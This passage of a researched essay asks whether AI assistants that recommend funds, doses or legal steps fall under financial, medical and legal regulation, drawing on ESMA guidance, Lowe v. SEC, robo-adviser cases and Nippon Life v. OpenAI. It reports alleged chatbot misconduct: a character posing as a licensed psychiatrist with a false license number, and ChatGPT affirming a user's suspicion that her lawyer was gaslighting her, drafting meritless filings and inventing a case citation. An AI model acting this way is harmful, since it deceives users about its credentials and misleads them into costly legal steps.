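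It probably wouldn't help the company to argue, on the third test, that a language model doesn't consider anyone's circumstances and only produces text that looks as if it had. ESMA asks how a reasonable observer would see the recommendation, and such an observer would think it took account of Maria's retirement.

Small differences in design can determine whether a website gives advice. ESMA describes a website that offers five funds, presents them neutrally and leaves customers to choose, which is not advice. A second website offers the same kind of funds but adds a button labeled "Find out which fund is suitable for you". Customers who press it answer questions about their goals and attitude to risk, and the site then highlights one or more funds that "might be suitable". This is advice, even though the firm had already checked that its customers understood they would not receive any.

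A third website lets customers filter hundreds of funds by region, risk score and other features. It gives no advice even if the filters leave only one fund, because the customers chose the criteria. A general assistant can resemble any of these websites, depending on the question. If Maria asks for a list of global share funds that charge less than 0.2 percent, it works as a filter. If she asks which of them is right for her, she is asking for a recommendation, like a customer who presses the button.

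### What a disclaimer changes

ESMA accepts that disclaimers can be useful. For example, if a firm has given a client recommendations in the past and the client now asks only for information, a disclaimer can truthfully make clear that the firm is not recommending anything this time.

A disclaimer can't change whether a statement is a recommendation. In one of ESMA's examples, an influencer called John opens a live question session by telling viewers not to treat his views as investment advice. Andrea asks whether to buy more of a share that has fallen 15 percent since he praised it. John tells everyone who already owns the share to hold on to it. He then tells Andrea that, since she is young, has money left and can take some risk, it makes sense to keep buying. ESMA considers his answer to Andrea investment advice, but not his remark to the other viewers. The same disclaimer preceded both,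 so the difference must come from what John said.

ESMA's position follows from the tests, which concern the service a firm actually provides. A firm that doesn't want to give advice has to train its staff and design its systems accordingly; calling the service "non-advised" in the paperwork isn't enough. Similarly, a disclaimer under the chat box wouldn't be enough for an AI company. It would have to change its assistant's answers, perhaps by having the assistant compare funds without choosing one for Maria.

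Other regulators take a similar view. The UK's version of the EU rule, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, forbids firms to create confusion about their responsibilities when they assess suitability. FINRA's rule bars brokers from disclaiming any responsibility under it. The SEC considers it inconsistent with the law for a contract to state that an adviser "will not act as a fiduciary", however sophisticated the client. An adviser and a client can agree to limit the job, for example to one financial plan with no later monitoring, but the adviser still owes a fiduciary duty within that job.

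A clear disclaimer can still affect whether an otherwise ambiguous exchange counts as a recommendation, though an instruction such as "Put $40,000 into Fund X" isn't ambiguous. When a firm guides customers through a series of questions, ESMA treats what the firm told them at the start as one of the factors that help decide whether it made a recommendation.

### An assistant that remembers

Suppose Maria asks an assistant for help with a budget in March and tells it about her savings, debts and retirement. In November she asks the same app, "Should I buy Fund X?" The assistant replies, "Yes, it's a good fund for the long term." The answer contains nothing about her, and the company may be able to prove that the software never accessed what she wrote in March.

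ESMA's briefing suggests this would be a weak defense. If a firm has collected relevant facts about a client, and the client can reasonably expect it to use them, the firm can't avoid making a personal recommendation by ignoring them. The expectation is more reasonable if the client returns through the same channel for a similar service. Maria used the same app both times, and both conversations were about her money. A clause in the terms saying that the assistant doesn't use stored facts for recommendations would not be enough if she could still reasonably expect it to use them.

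Clients can't always expect a firm to use the information it holds about them. ESMA gives the example of a customer who supplies information for a mortgage and later uses the same firm's online service to place her own orders, without advice. She can't reasonably assume that the firm is consulting her mortgage file. With an AI assistant, it is harder to judge what a user can expect, because she uses one chat box for everything. If Maria had mentioned her salary only while drafting a job application, she would have been using the same channel for a quite different service. If she had switched off the assistant's memory, she would have little reason to expect it to know anything about her.

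So a company whose assistant remembers people's finances but uses the facts badly could be in the worst position, because the law might treat its answers as personal recommendations even though they are no better than general ones. Old facts are a particular problem because the SEC generally expects an adviser with a continuing relationship to keep a client's profile up to date, and news of a retirement or a divorce can be reason to ask again. An assistant that still has Maria's debts on file after she has paid them off would fall short of that standard.

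The discussion above applies ESMA's briefing to chatbots, which the briefing doesn't mention. ESMA wrote it mainly for supervisors of investment firms, and it is not binding. It does cover automated systems that deal with clients, and regulators may use it to judge whether an unregulated business needs authorization. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, says influencers can use it to assess their own services, and an AI company could do the same.

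A company might also accept that its assistant gives investment advice but claim an exemption. MiFID II exempts some advice that is incidental to another professional activity or that nobody pays for specifically. The company could say that Maria's subscription pays for a general assistant that also writes letters and plans holidays. ESMA's point that free advice can still be advice doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the definition of advice and not the exemptions. The briefing leaves the exemptions largely unexamined.

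### The newsletter argument

The best argument that an assistant falls outside the duty comes from American law. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, whether directly or in writing. But it excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how far that exclusion reaches.

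Christopher Lowe ran an advisory company that was registered from 1974 to 1981. During those years courts convicted him of several offenses, including misappropriating a client's money. In 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred him from working with any investment adviser. He kept selling newsletters, one of which had 3,000 to 19,000 subscribers and told them which shares to buy, hold or sell. The SEC tried to stop him, but the Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the Act's exclusion because they were disinterested, went to the general public and offered no advice tailored to any client. It held that comments on particular securities did not make them personal. Three of the eight justices who took part thought that the Act did cover Lowe, but that banning his newsletters would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

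This gives an AI company a strong argument. It seems odd to make a company register before its assistant may mention a share when an unregistered convicted fraudster may tell thousands of strangers to buy one. The assistant is open to everyone, has no control over Maria's money and may have no stake in Fund X. Everyone consults the same model, much as every subscriber received the same newsletter. And Congress wrote the exclusion because it didn't want to license the press.

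The comparison between the model and the newsletter is the weak point. Lowe's subscribers all read the same text, whereas Maria reads a reply that the assistant wrote in response to her age and plans, and perhaps nobody else will see it. The Court held that the Act applies to people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", in writing or in speech. It presumed that Lowe's newsletters were exempt only as long as his communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal".

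Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial court barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and before the Supreme Court he did not contest the ban on a hotline for personalized advice. A conversation with an assistant is much closer to that hotline than to the newsletter. It doesn't fit "regular circulation" well either. The Court stressed that nothing suggested Lowe had timed his issues to market events, but an assistant answers whenever someone asks, and many people will ask on the day prices fall.

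The company's better reply is that no person is advising Maria. The Court wrote of "person-to-person relationships", and nobody at the company knows that she exists. Justice White, writing for the three, described a professional as someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and purports to exercise judgment in light of the client's needs. Software arguably does neither. But the SEC holds automated advisers to the same fiduciary duty as human ones, so the lack of a human adviser can't be a complete answer. White's word "purports" also concerns appearances, and software that begins a reply with "You retire in four years, so" appears to exercise judgment for Maria. His opinion isn't binding, though, and the Court was ruling on printed newsletters.

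The exclusion may well protect an assistant that explains how funds work, or that gives the same list of funds to everyone who asks. It offers much less protection for what the assistant told Maria. Even without the exclusion, the company would be an investment adviser only if it also received compensation and was in the business of advising people about securities. A company that sells a general assistant could dispute that it is in that business, and *Lowe* offers little guidance on this because Lowe's newsletters were only about investment.

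## How robo-advisers are built and regulated

Companies that run robo-advisers accept that they give investment advice. In the United States, as the SEC (2017) notes, they are registered investment advisers, so they owe Maria the same duties as a human adviser. They have to meet those duties mostly through software.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

Suppose Maria opens an account with a robo-adviser. She answers about ten questions on topics such as her age, her income, when she will need the money, and what she would do if her investments fell by a fifth. The software gives each answer points and combines the points into a risk score. Each range of scores corresponds to one of perhaps ten ready-made portfolios, which hold the same few share and bond funds in different proportions.

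The recommended portfolio depends heavily on how the software combines the points. Say Maria scores 8 out of 10 for her willingness to take risks but only 2 for her ability to bear a loss, because she will have to pay for her mother's care home. Averaging the two gives 5, which would put her in a medium-risk portfolio whose losses she can't afford. Using the lower score is more careful and fits FINRA's definition of risk tolerance better.

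After the software has bought the portfolio, it keeps the proportions roughly constant, which is called rebalancing. If Maria has $60,000 in shares and $60,000 in bonds, and shares fall by 40 percent while bonds hold their value, only 37.5 percent of her money is in shares. The software then moves $12,000 from bonds into shares to restore the even split, which few people would do themselves during a crash.

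### A formula for the share of wealth in shares

The ready-made portfolios usually come from a model that weighs expected return against risk. The simplest is a rule that the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969:

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here w is the fraction of a person's wealth to hold in shares, μ is the expected yearly return on shares, and r is the yearly return on a safe investment, so μ − r is the expected excess return. The volatility of shares, σ, is the standard deviation of their yearly returns. The investor's risk aversion, γ, is the only quantity on the right-hand side that describes Maria. A risk questionnaire is in effect an attempt to estimate γ.

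Suppose Maria must toss a coin and will win or lose $12,000, a tenth of her savings. She would pay about $1,800 to avoid the toss if her γ were 3, and about $3,500 if it were 6.

If the expected excess return is 5 percent and volatility is 18 percent, a γ of 3 gives 0.05 / (3 × 0.18²), or about 51 percent in shares. A γ of 6 gives half as much, about 26 percent. The table compares Maria's losses if the market falls 40 percent and the rest of her money keeps its value.

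| Share of savings in shares | Amount in shares | Loss | Savings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $120,000 | $48,000 | $72,000 |
| 51% (γ = 3) | $61,700 | $24,700 | $95,300 |
| 26% (γ = 6) | $30,900 | $12,300 | $107,700 |

The assistant's suggestion of $40,000 in Fund X would be reasonable for someone with a γ of about 4.6, but the assistant asked nothing that could show whether that was Maria's γ.

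Her other circumstances can matter more than her attitude to risk. "Wealth" in the formula means everything she will live on, not just the account she asks about. Suppose she has a secure pension worth $300,000 today. Her wealth is then $420,000, and with a γ of 3 she should hold $216,000 in shares, more than all her savings. Even with a γ of 6 she should hold $108,000. If she instead has to set aside $90,000 for three years of her mother's care, she has only $30,000 to invest, and with a γ of 3 she should hold about $15,400 in shares.

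Merton's formula doesn't include her retirement date. Under his simplest assumptions, the right fraction to hold in shares is the same whether someone invests for four years or forty. Young people can still usually hold more of their savings in shares, because they have decades of wages ahead of them. Those wages count as wealth, and for most people they are steadier than shares. A robo-adviser that moves clients out of shares as they approach retirement is roughly accounting for the fact that they have fewer wages left to earn.

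The least reliable input is the expected excess return, which even a perfect questionnaire about Maria couldn't reveal. Past data can't settle it, because with a volatility of 18 percent, even a hundred years of returns would fix the average only to within about 3.5 percentage points either way. For a γ of 3, an excess return of 1.5 percent would put 15 percent of Maria's money in shares, and one of 8.5 percent would put 87 percent there.

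### The same client, different portfolios

FINRA's *Report on Digital Investment Advice* (2016) compared what seven automated services recommended for the same imaginary client, a 27-year-old saving for retirement. The recommended proportion in shares ranged from about 50 to about 90 percent. The comparison is ten years old and covers one easy case, but we would expect such a spread from the formula, because two companies could agree about the client and still recommend very different portfolios if they disagreed about future returns.

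Maria's portfolio would depend a good deal on which company she chose, though the spread doesn't show that any of the services misjudged her.

Human advisers don't set a high standard for personalization. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) found that among Canadian households, the identity of a client's adviser explained more about the riskiness of the portfolio than the client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and other traits did. Advisers tended to recommend what they held themselves. A robo-adviser at least gives the same portfolio to clients who give the same answers.

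How well those answers measure risk tolerance depends on the kind of question. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk-taking. People's descriptions of themselves agreed fairly well with one another and were stable when some participants repeated them six months later. Their choices in gambling tasks were less stable and matched the self-descriptions poorly. This favors plain questions about attitudes over hypothetical bets. But even a stable answer may predict behavior poorly, because someone who has never lived through a crash can be consistently wrong about how they would behave in one.

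### How regulators adapted the duties

Much of the guidance on robo-advisers tries to make up for a web form's inability to notice a client's hesitation and ask about it, as a human adviser can. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs in on Robo-Advisers* (2017) explains that the SEC staff's 2017 guidance deals with disclosure, suitability and compliance programs. The guidance is not binding, but it describes how the staff think a firm can meet its existing duties.

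The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questionnaires gather enough information and whether clients understand the questions, and perhaps add pop-up explanations of difficult terms. They also warned firms not to imply that they provide a comprehensive financial plan if they ignore a client's debts or taxes. A robo-adviser can offer Maria a narrower service that leaves out her credit card debt, as long as it doesn't imply that the debt has been considered.

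ESMA's suitability guidelines, updated in 2023, discourage firms from relying on clients' opinions of themselves. Asking Maria which funds she has bought, and how often, is better than asking whether she is an experienced investor. Both ESMA and the SEC staff want firms to catch inconsistent answers. If Maria says she wants the highest possible growth and also that she couldn't bear any loss, the software should not just average the two answers. It could point out the conflict and ask again, or refer her to a person.

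The rules for testing resemble those for other critical software. ESMA expects a firm to document how its algorithm works, test it before and after launch, control who can change it, and suspend the service if it finds an error. The Australian regulator, ASIC, set similar expectations in its 2016 guide to digital advice. It also wants firms to screen out people the service doesn't suit, to have staff who understand the algorithm, and to have a qualified person review the advice. The firm is responsible for the software's mistakes, as it would be for an employee's.

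In 2021 SEC examiners reported that nearly all the automated advisers they had inspected had received a letter listing deficiencies. Some based their advice on only a few facts about each client, and many didn't test whether it fitted the client's stated goals. In 2024 the SEC narrowed the rule that lets small online advisers register with it instead of with individual states. To qualify, a firm must now have a working interactive website through which it advises more than one client on an ongoing basis.

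### Schwab and Wealthfront

Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee, but according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022), clients had to hold a set proportion of their money in cash. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) puts the proportion at 6 to 29.4 percent. Maria, with $120,000, would have held between $7,200 and about $35,300 in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid.

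According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from 2015 to 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns for the same amount of risk. Three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, and to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings.

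Holding cash can be reasonable, and the assistant told Maria to keep two-thirds of her savings in cash. The problem was that the company didn't disclose its reason for holding cash. No client could have discovered that reason from a single portfolio, but the SEC could compare the company's public description with its internal analysis.

The 2018 Wealthfront case concerned a service meant to reduce clients' taxes. Wealthfront's software sold investments that had lost value, so that clients could deduct the losses from their taxable gains, and bought similar ones in their place. US tax law disallows the deduction for a wash sale, in which the investor buys substantially the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored their accounts for wash sales, but it didn't, and they occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts that used the service.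 Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

In both cases, the SEC showed that the software did something other than what the company had told clients. It did not have to show that a portfolio was unsuitable for a particular client. Such a discrepancy is easier to prove when the company has published a description of a fixed process. An AI company seldom promises that its assistant will choose investments by any particular method, so a regulator has less to hold it to.

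### Suggestions for groups of people

Only about 9 percent of UK consumers get traditional financial advice, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI that the FCA's board commissioned. To reach some of the others, the UK has created targeted support, a service between general information and personal advice. Firms with the required permission have been able to offer it since April 6, 2026, under the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025).

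Targeted support consists of one-off recommendations to groups of consumers with shared needs, according to CMS's *Targeted support*. The firm identifies a situation in which people could use help, defines a group of people in that situation, and prepares a suggestion for the group. It then checks that a customer belongs to the group before making the suggestion (A&O Shearman, *Cheat sheet—FCA’s new targeted support regime summary*, 2025).

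To take an invented example, a pension company might define a group of people aged 55 to 65 who will retire within five years, have large savings and have no expensive debt. It might suggest that they keep several years' spending in cash and put the rest of their savings in a cautious fund. If the company properly checks whether Maria fits this group, it will find out about her credit card debt and won't make her the suggestion.

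The firm would find out about Maria's debt only because debt is part of the definition. TLT's *FCA’s guidance on targeted support in consumer segment design consideration for firms* notes that firms needn't collect more information than targeted support requires, and may make reasonable assumptions if there is evidence for them and they don't affect whether the suggestion is suitable. But a firm can't ignore relevant facts it already has. A bank that issued Maria's credit card would know about the debt without asking.

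The standard also differs from the one for full advice. Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025) quotes the central test, which is whether the firm has reasonable grounds to think that the support would put the client in "a better position" than no support would. This test accounts for the harm of leaving people without help, but it also allows suggestions that may be worse than what a good adviser would have recommended after an hour with Maria.

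The FCA deliberately limited how personal targeted support can become. JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions* reports that firms may not define groups in the kind of detail used for full investment advice, and must tell customers that they are getting targeted support. A general assistant can use everything Maria types. Regulated firms told Mills that they are not allowed to offer similarly personal help, while unregulated AI platforms have comparable influence over consumers.

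### Where general assistants stand

As of late 2026, the FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. The reason, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA finds young investors put their trust in AI*, is that general tools respond to all sorts of prompts but "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice".

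In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, written for financial advisers, Fatchett (2026) argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". He has a point, because the FCA's reason concerns what a tool is for, while its guidance to investment firms is based on what a customer could reasonably expect. Maria could reasonably think that "put $40,000 into Fund X" was meant for her. However, UK law regulates investment advice only if it is given "by way of business", and it isn't obvious how that test applies to a company that sells a general-purpose tool.

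Schwab's clients got $187 million because the law already covered its robo-adviser. Mills found that personalized AI recommendations are likely to resemble regulated activity but may fall outside the law, and he urged the FCA to review the question within three to six months of his July report. Lawyers would examine how the business test and the line between advice and guidance apply to conversations. Mills was also concerned that if AI companies start to earn referral fees or sell placement in their answers, services much like regulated ones could become established before regulators adapt.

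The FCA has chosen a lighter response for now. It told firms that it does not plan extra rules for AI, and in October its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said it would not press for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The same week, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", as Grice reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (2026). She set no deadline, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

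The FCA's own surveys suggest that those disclaimers should cover regulation and compensation. In July it questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 73 percent knew that AI can provide inaccurate information. But 44 percent wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32 percent expected compensation from an official scheme if AI advice went wrong. Consumers more broadly also misunderstand their protections. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, EconoTimes reports, only 40 percent correctly said that someone who took investment advice from a general AI tool would have no formal recourse.

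The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" therefore repeats what most of these investors already know. Many of them would learn something new from "If you lose money by following this, no compensation scheme covers you." Experiments on financial warnings can help show whether it would also change what they do.

American regulators have approached AI mainly through the firms they already supervise. The SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive software in 2023 and withdrew it in 2025. The rule would have covered only brokers and investment advisers, so it wouldn't have applied to an AI company that is neither. Whether such a company is regulated as an adviser still depends on the definition in the 1940 Act. FINRA, which oversees brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, but it has no authority over the makers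 of AI assistants.

ESMA likewise told firms in 2024 that they remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI, including when employees use a public chatbot without permission. In 2025 it warned investors about the risks of relying on public AI tools. ASIC's guide to digital advice is for businesses that hold or need an advice license. Australian law treats advice as personal if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have considered their circumstances. An AI assistant's answer could meet that test if it refers to when the user plans to retire.

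Regulated firms remain responsible for AI that third parties supply, as the FCA repeated when it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. Maria could therefore get the same answer from the same model in her bank's app and in the AI company's, but with quite different protection.

### Which controls would work in a conversation

Several robo-adviser controls don't need a fixed questionnaire. An AI company could make its assistant ask about debts, pensions and large future costs before it suggests an amount, and a simple instruction like the one Hua and colleagues gave medical chatbots might partly achieve this. The assistant may well be better than a form at resolving contradictory answers, because it can ask Maria what she meant. The company could also keep records, rerun a set of test conversations after every update, make a named person responsible,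 and switch off fund recommendations if it found a serious error.

One clear advantage of conversation over a form is that people can mention things the form doesn't cover. If a robo-adviser's form has no question about relatives, Maria's answers won't include the care home. But she might mention her mother to an assistant simply because she is worried.

Testing is much harder to transfer to AI assistants. A questionnaire with ten questions and five possible answers to each has about 9.8 million combinations. A computer can run them all, and a person can inspect all ten possible portfolios. Nobody can list every way Maria might describe her finances, and an assistant may suggest $40,000 one day and $60,000 the next in response to the same words. Its owner can test only a sample of conversations, which may not include a rare but serious error.

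Meeting the duty to understand the product also depends on having a short list of funds. A robo-adviser's staff can study a dozen funds closely, but an assistant can name any of thousands, including one that has since raised its charges or closed. The company that runs the assistant could restrict it to a dozen funds, but if the company earned fees from some funds, it would have the same temptation as Schwab to choose those.

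A compromise is to let the assistant talk to the client and pass the facts to a conventional robo-adviser, which then chooses the portfolio. The existing controls would still apply to that choice. The new risk is that the assistant could record the client's answers incorrectly, for instance if Maria wrote "I don't owe anything apart from the cards" and it recorded that she had no debt. Maria could catch many such errors if she saw the completed form before the robo-adviser used it.

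An AI company may have a legal reason not to give its assistant a suitability questionnaire, a vetted list of funds or a qualified reviewer. The FCA leaves general assistants alone because they aren't set up to give financial advice, and an assistant with these features would look very much like one that is. The company could then have more legal duties than a competitor whose assistant tells Maria to buy Fund X without asking her anything.

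## Licensing rules for medical and legal advice

Financial regulators prescribe much of how a firm must arrive at its advice, including the questions it asks and the records it keeps. In medicine and law, the state relies more on controlling who does the work, by licensing individuals and largely leaving the method to them. If something goes wrong, a court asks whether the professional met the standard of care, meaning the skill and care a reasonably competent member of the profession would have shown in the same situation. Anyone who does work reserved for license holders without a license commits unauthorized practice, even if the work is good.

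If a doctor halves the dose of a patient's new blood-pressure tablets because they make him dizzy, and he later has a stroke and sues, other doctors will testify about what a careful colleague would have asked and done. No statute lists the questions the doctor must ask before changing the dose. The doctor may have been wrong but not negligent, because a careful doctor could have made the same mistake. An AI assistant that told the patient to halve the dose has no license to lose, and it isn't obvious whose competence a court should compare it with. Courts may soon have to decide, since users have begun to bring injury claims, including the Florida pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

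A professional can owe this duty after one short conversation. In *Togstad*, a 1980 Minnesota case, a woman asked a lawyer whether her paralyzed husband had a claim against the people who had treated him. The lawyer said he didn't think so and charged her nothing. She let the matter drop, the deadline for suing passed, and the law firm ended up owing the couple about $650,000. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) draws on the court's test of whether a reasonable person would rely on the advice in those circumstances. The test resembles ESMA's question about what a client could reasonably expect, but it was written for licensed professionals.

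A lawyer's license also protects what the client says. *Designed to Cross*, by Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, describes two federal rulings on AI conversations from the same day in February 2026. A New York judge held that a criminal defendant could not withhold from prosecutors documents he had made with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant's own lawyer had not told him to use it. A Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself, since she was in effect her own lawyer. A tenant who describes her case to an assistant therefore can't assume that her landlord will never read what she wrote.

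### Where information becomes practice

State medical laws generally allow only licensed professionals to diagnose, treat and prescribe, and many also forbid people to pose as doctors. Mentioning a known side effect breaks neither rule, but "The tablets are causing your dizziness, so take half" is both a diagnosis and a treatment. An unlicensed person who said it for money would face legal trouble in most states.

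On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which users create chatbot characters. The suit relies on the rule against posing as a doctor in the state's decades-old Medical Practice Act, not on any new AI law, according to Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem*. One character, Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator told Emilie about feeling sad and empty and asked whether medication might help. Emilie allegedly answered that assessing this was "within my remit as a Doctor", according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the character also claimed a Pennsylvania license, gave a false license number, and had had about 45,500 interactions with users by April.

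Character.AI tells users that its characters are not real people and that they should treat what the characters write as fiction. The company can argue that nobody who has read this would mistake Emilie for a psychiatrist. The state can answer that a general notice doesn't cancel a specific lie, especially one that includes a license number. Even if Pennsylvania wins, the ruling may have little bearing on an assistant that says it is an AI and then tells the dizzy man to take half a tablet. No court had ruled on the allegations when Duane Morris described them.

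In law, the range of work reserved for licensed professionals can be much wider. Illinois courts define legal practice to include drafting court papers and, in general, "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Read literally, that covers an answer to "Can my landlord evict me for this?", although an AI company could dispute that its users are clients. England and Wales reserve only a short list of activities, such as conducting a lawsuit or speaking for someone in court. Anyone there may give legal advice, so an assistant could answer an English tenant's question without raising the issue of unlicensed practice.

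American restrictions must also be compatible with free speech, as the licensing of investment newsletters had to be in *Lowe*. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, wanted volunteers without law degrees to advise people whom creditors had sued. A trial judge blocked the state from prosecuting the volunteers in 2022, but an appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and told the judge to apply a test more favorable to the state. An AI company can't count on the Constitution to protect its assistant if a state may stop a trained volunteer from helping a debtor fill in a form.

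### Medical software and the "not for diagnosis" label

Licensing laws govern who practices medicine, while separate rules govern the products used in it. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may then require evidence of safety and effectiveness before the maker sells it. The FDA does not rely only on the maker's stated intent and can also infer intent from the product's advertising, design and distribution.

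In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's guidance on this exclusion, which it revised in January 2026, sets out four conditions:

1. The software doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional.
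4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The revision relaxed the policy somewhat. The FDA used to expect such software to offer several options. It now doesn't plan to enforce its device rules against software that offers only one, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

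The exclusion could cover a program that suggests a lower dose to the dizzy man's doctor, but not one that suggests it to the man himself, because he isn't a health professional. The second program is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and even then, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk products for patients.

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement is evidence of intent, but it doesn't settle whether the product is a medical device. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device. Whoop called it a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Six months later the agency relaxed its wellness policy to allow some features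 of this kind if companies promote them only for wellness, so a company's description of its product now counts for more. The UK's device regulator won't accept a general statement that a product is not a medical device if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

The label is most believable when a company sells a general assistant for everything from recipes to code. It is harder to believe for a separate health product that invites people to connect their medical records, and harder still if the product regularly diagnoses them and recommends medication.

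### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The most direct test of whether an AI company can commit unauthorized practice is a lawsuit in federal court in Chicago. The plaintiff is a company that was the user's opponent, rather than a user who received bad advice.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer, Nippon Express USA. Nippon Life (2026) states in its complaint that it approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019, then stopped paying in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled under the policy. By its account, she sued in 2022. In January 2024 she accepted a payment and gave up all claims over the policy, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

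A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement because it might be based on errors and omissions. He answered on January 7, 2025 that she had signed a release and that the case was over. She uploaded his answer to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly replied that he was, and that he had dismissed her perspective and was trying to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. One of the arguments in it was that her lawyers had pressured her to sign a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion in February, writing that her "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the lawsuit.

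She had meanwhile started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 30 further filings in the old case and 58 in the new one. However, its lists include at least one document twice, and in a later brief it claims only "over sixty". One filing was a subpoena demanding surveillance records within five days, in a case that had been closed for a year. In another, she asked the court to make Nippon's lawyer prove that he had been injured in an accident.

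A third filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina, but no such decision exists. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide an arbitration case of that name in 2011, so the citation may be a garbled version of a real one. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave the same false citation. Nippon infers that ChatGPT wrote the other filings, partly because of their tone and layout, including a small scales-of-justice icon. Those features are weak evidence that ChatGPT wrote any single document, but Dela Torre had told the court that ChatGPT was designed to help people like her.

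Nippon sued OpenAI on March 4, 2026 and made three claims:

- **Interference with a contract:** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, knowingly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process:** OpenAI helped her use court procedures to harass Nippon.
- **Unauthorized practice:** OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted court papers in Illinois without a license.

It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois or helping Dela Torre with legal matters.

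#### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

On May 15, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that ChatGPT is a tool and not a lawyer. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its position that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and "entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so". It was up to her judge to decide whether her arguments were any good. OpenAI also pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

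Houston Harbaugh's *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File* sets out several narrower objections in the motion. According to the motion, Illinois doesn't allow interference claims based on conduct in an earlier lawsuit, and it gives people immunity for what they file in court. Asking a court to set aside a release doesn't breach the release. Abuse of process requires misusing a power such as arrest or seizure, so filing too many motions isn't enough. Finally, the motion argues that Nippon, an insurer, can't sue over unauthorized practice because only licensed lawyers can.

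These objections may decide the case without any ruling on AI. The point about self-representation matters more for people outside the case. People who can't afford a lawyer have long borrowed form books and asked court staff for help. According to Pierga, people without lawyers brought half of all new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025. Judges already have ways to deal with bad filings. A Missouri court fined one such litigant $10,000 over invented cases. In January 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois declined to punish another, but reminded people who represent themselves that they are responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

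#### Nippon's reply

Nippon answered on July 3 that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argued that a manufacturer is responsible for its product even though the product has no intentions, and cited earlier cases against the makers of a game-playing bot, a hiring platform and a website that wrote demand letters to insurers. It also argued that persistent, goal-directed behavior can count as intent, and that a court shouldn't decide this before hearing evidence. OpenAI responds that persistence is not enough and that the AI would have to desire the outcome.

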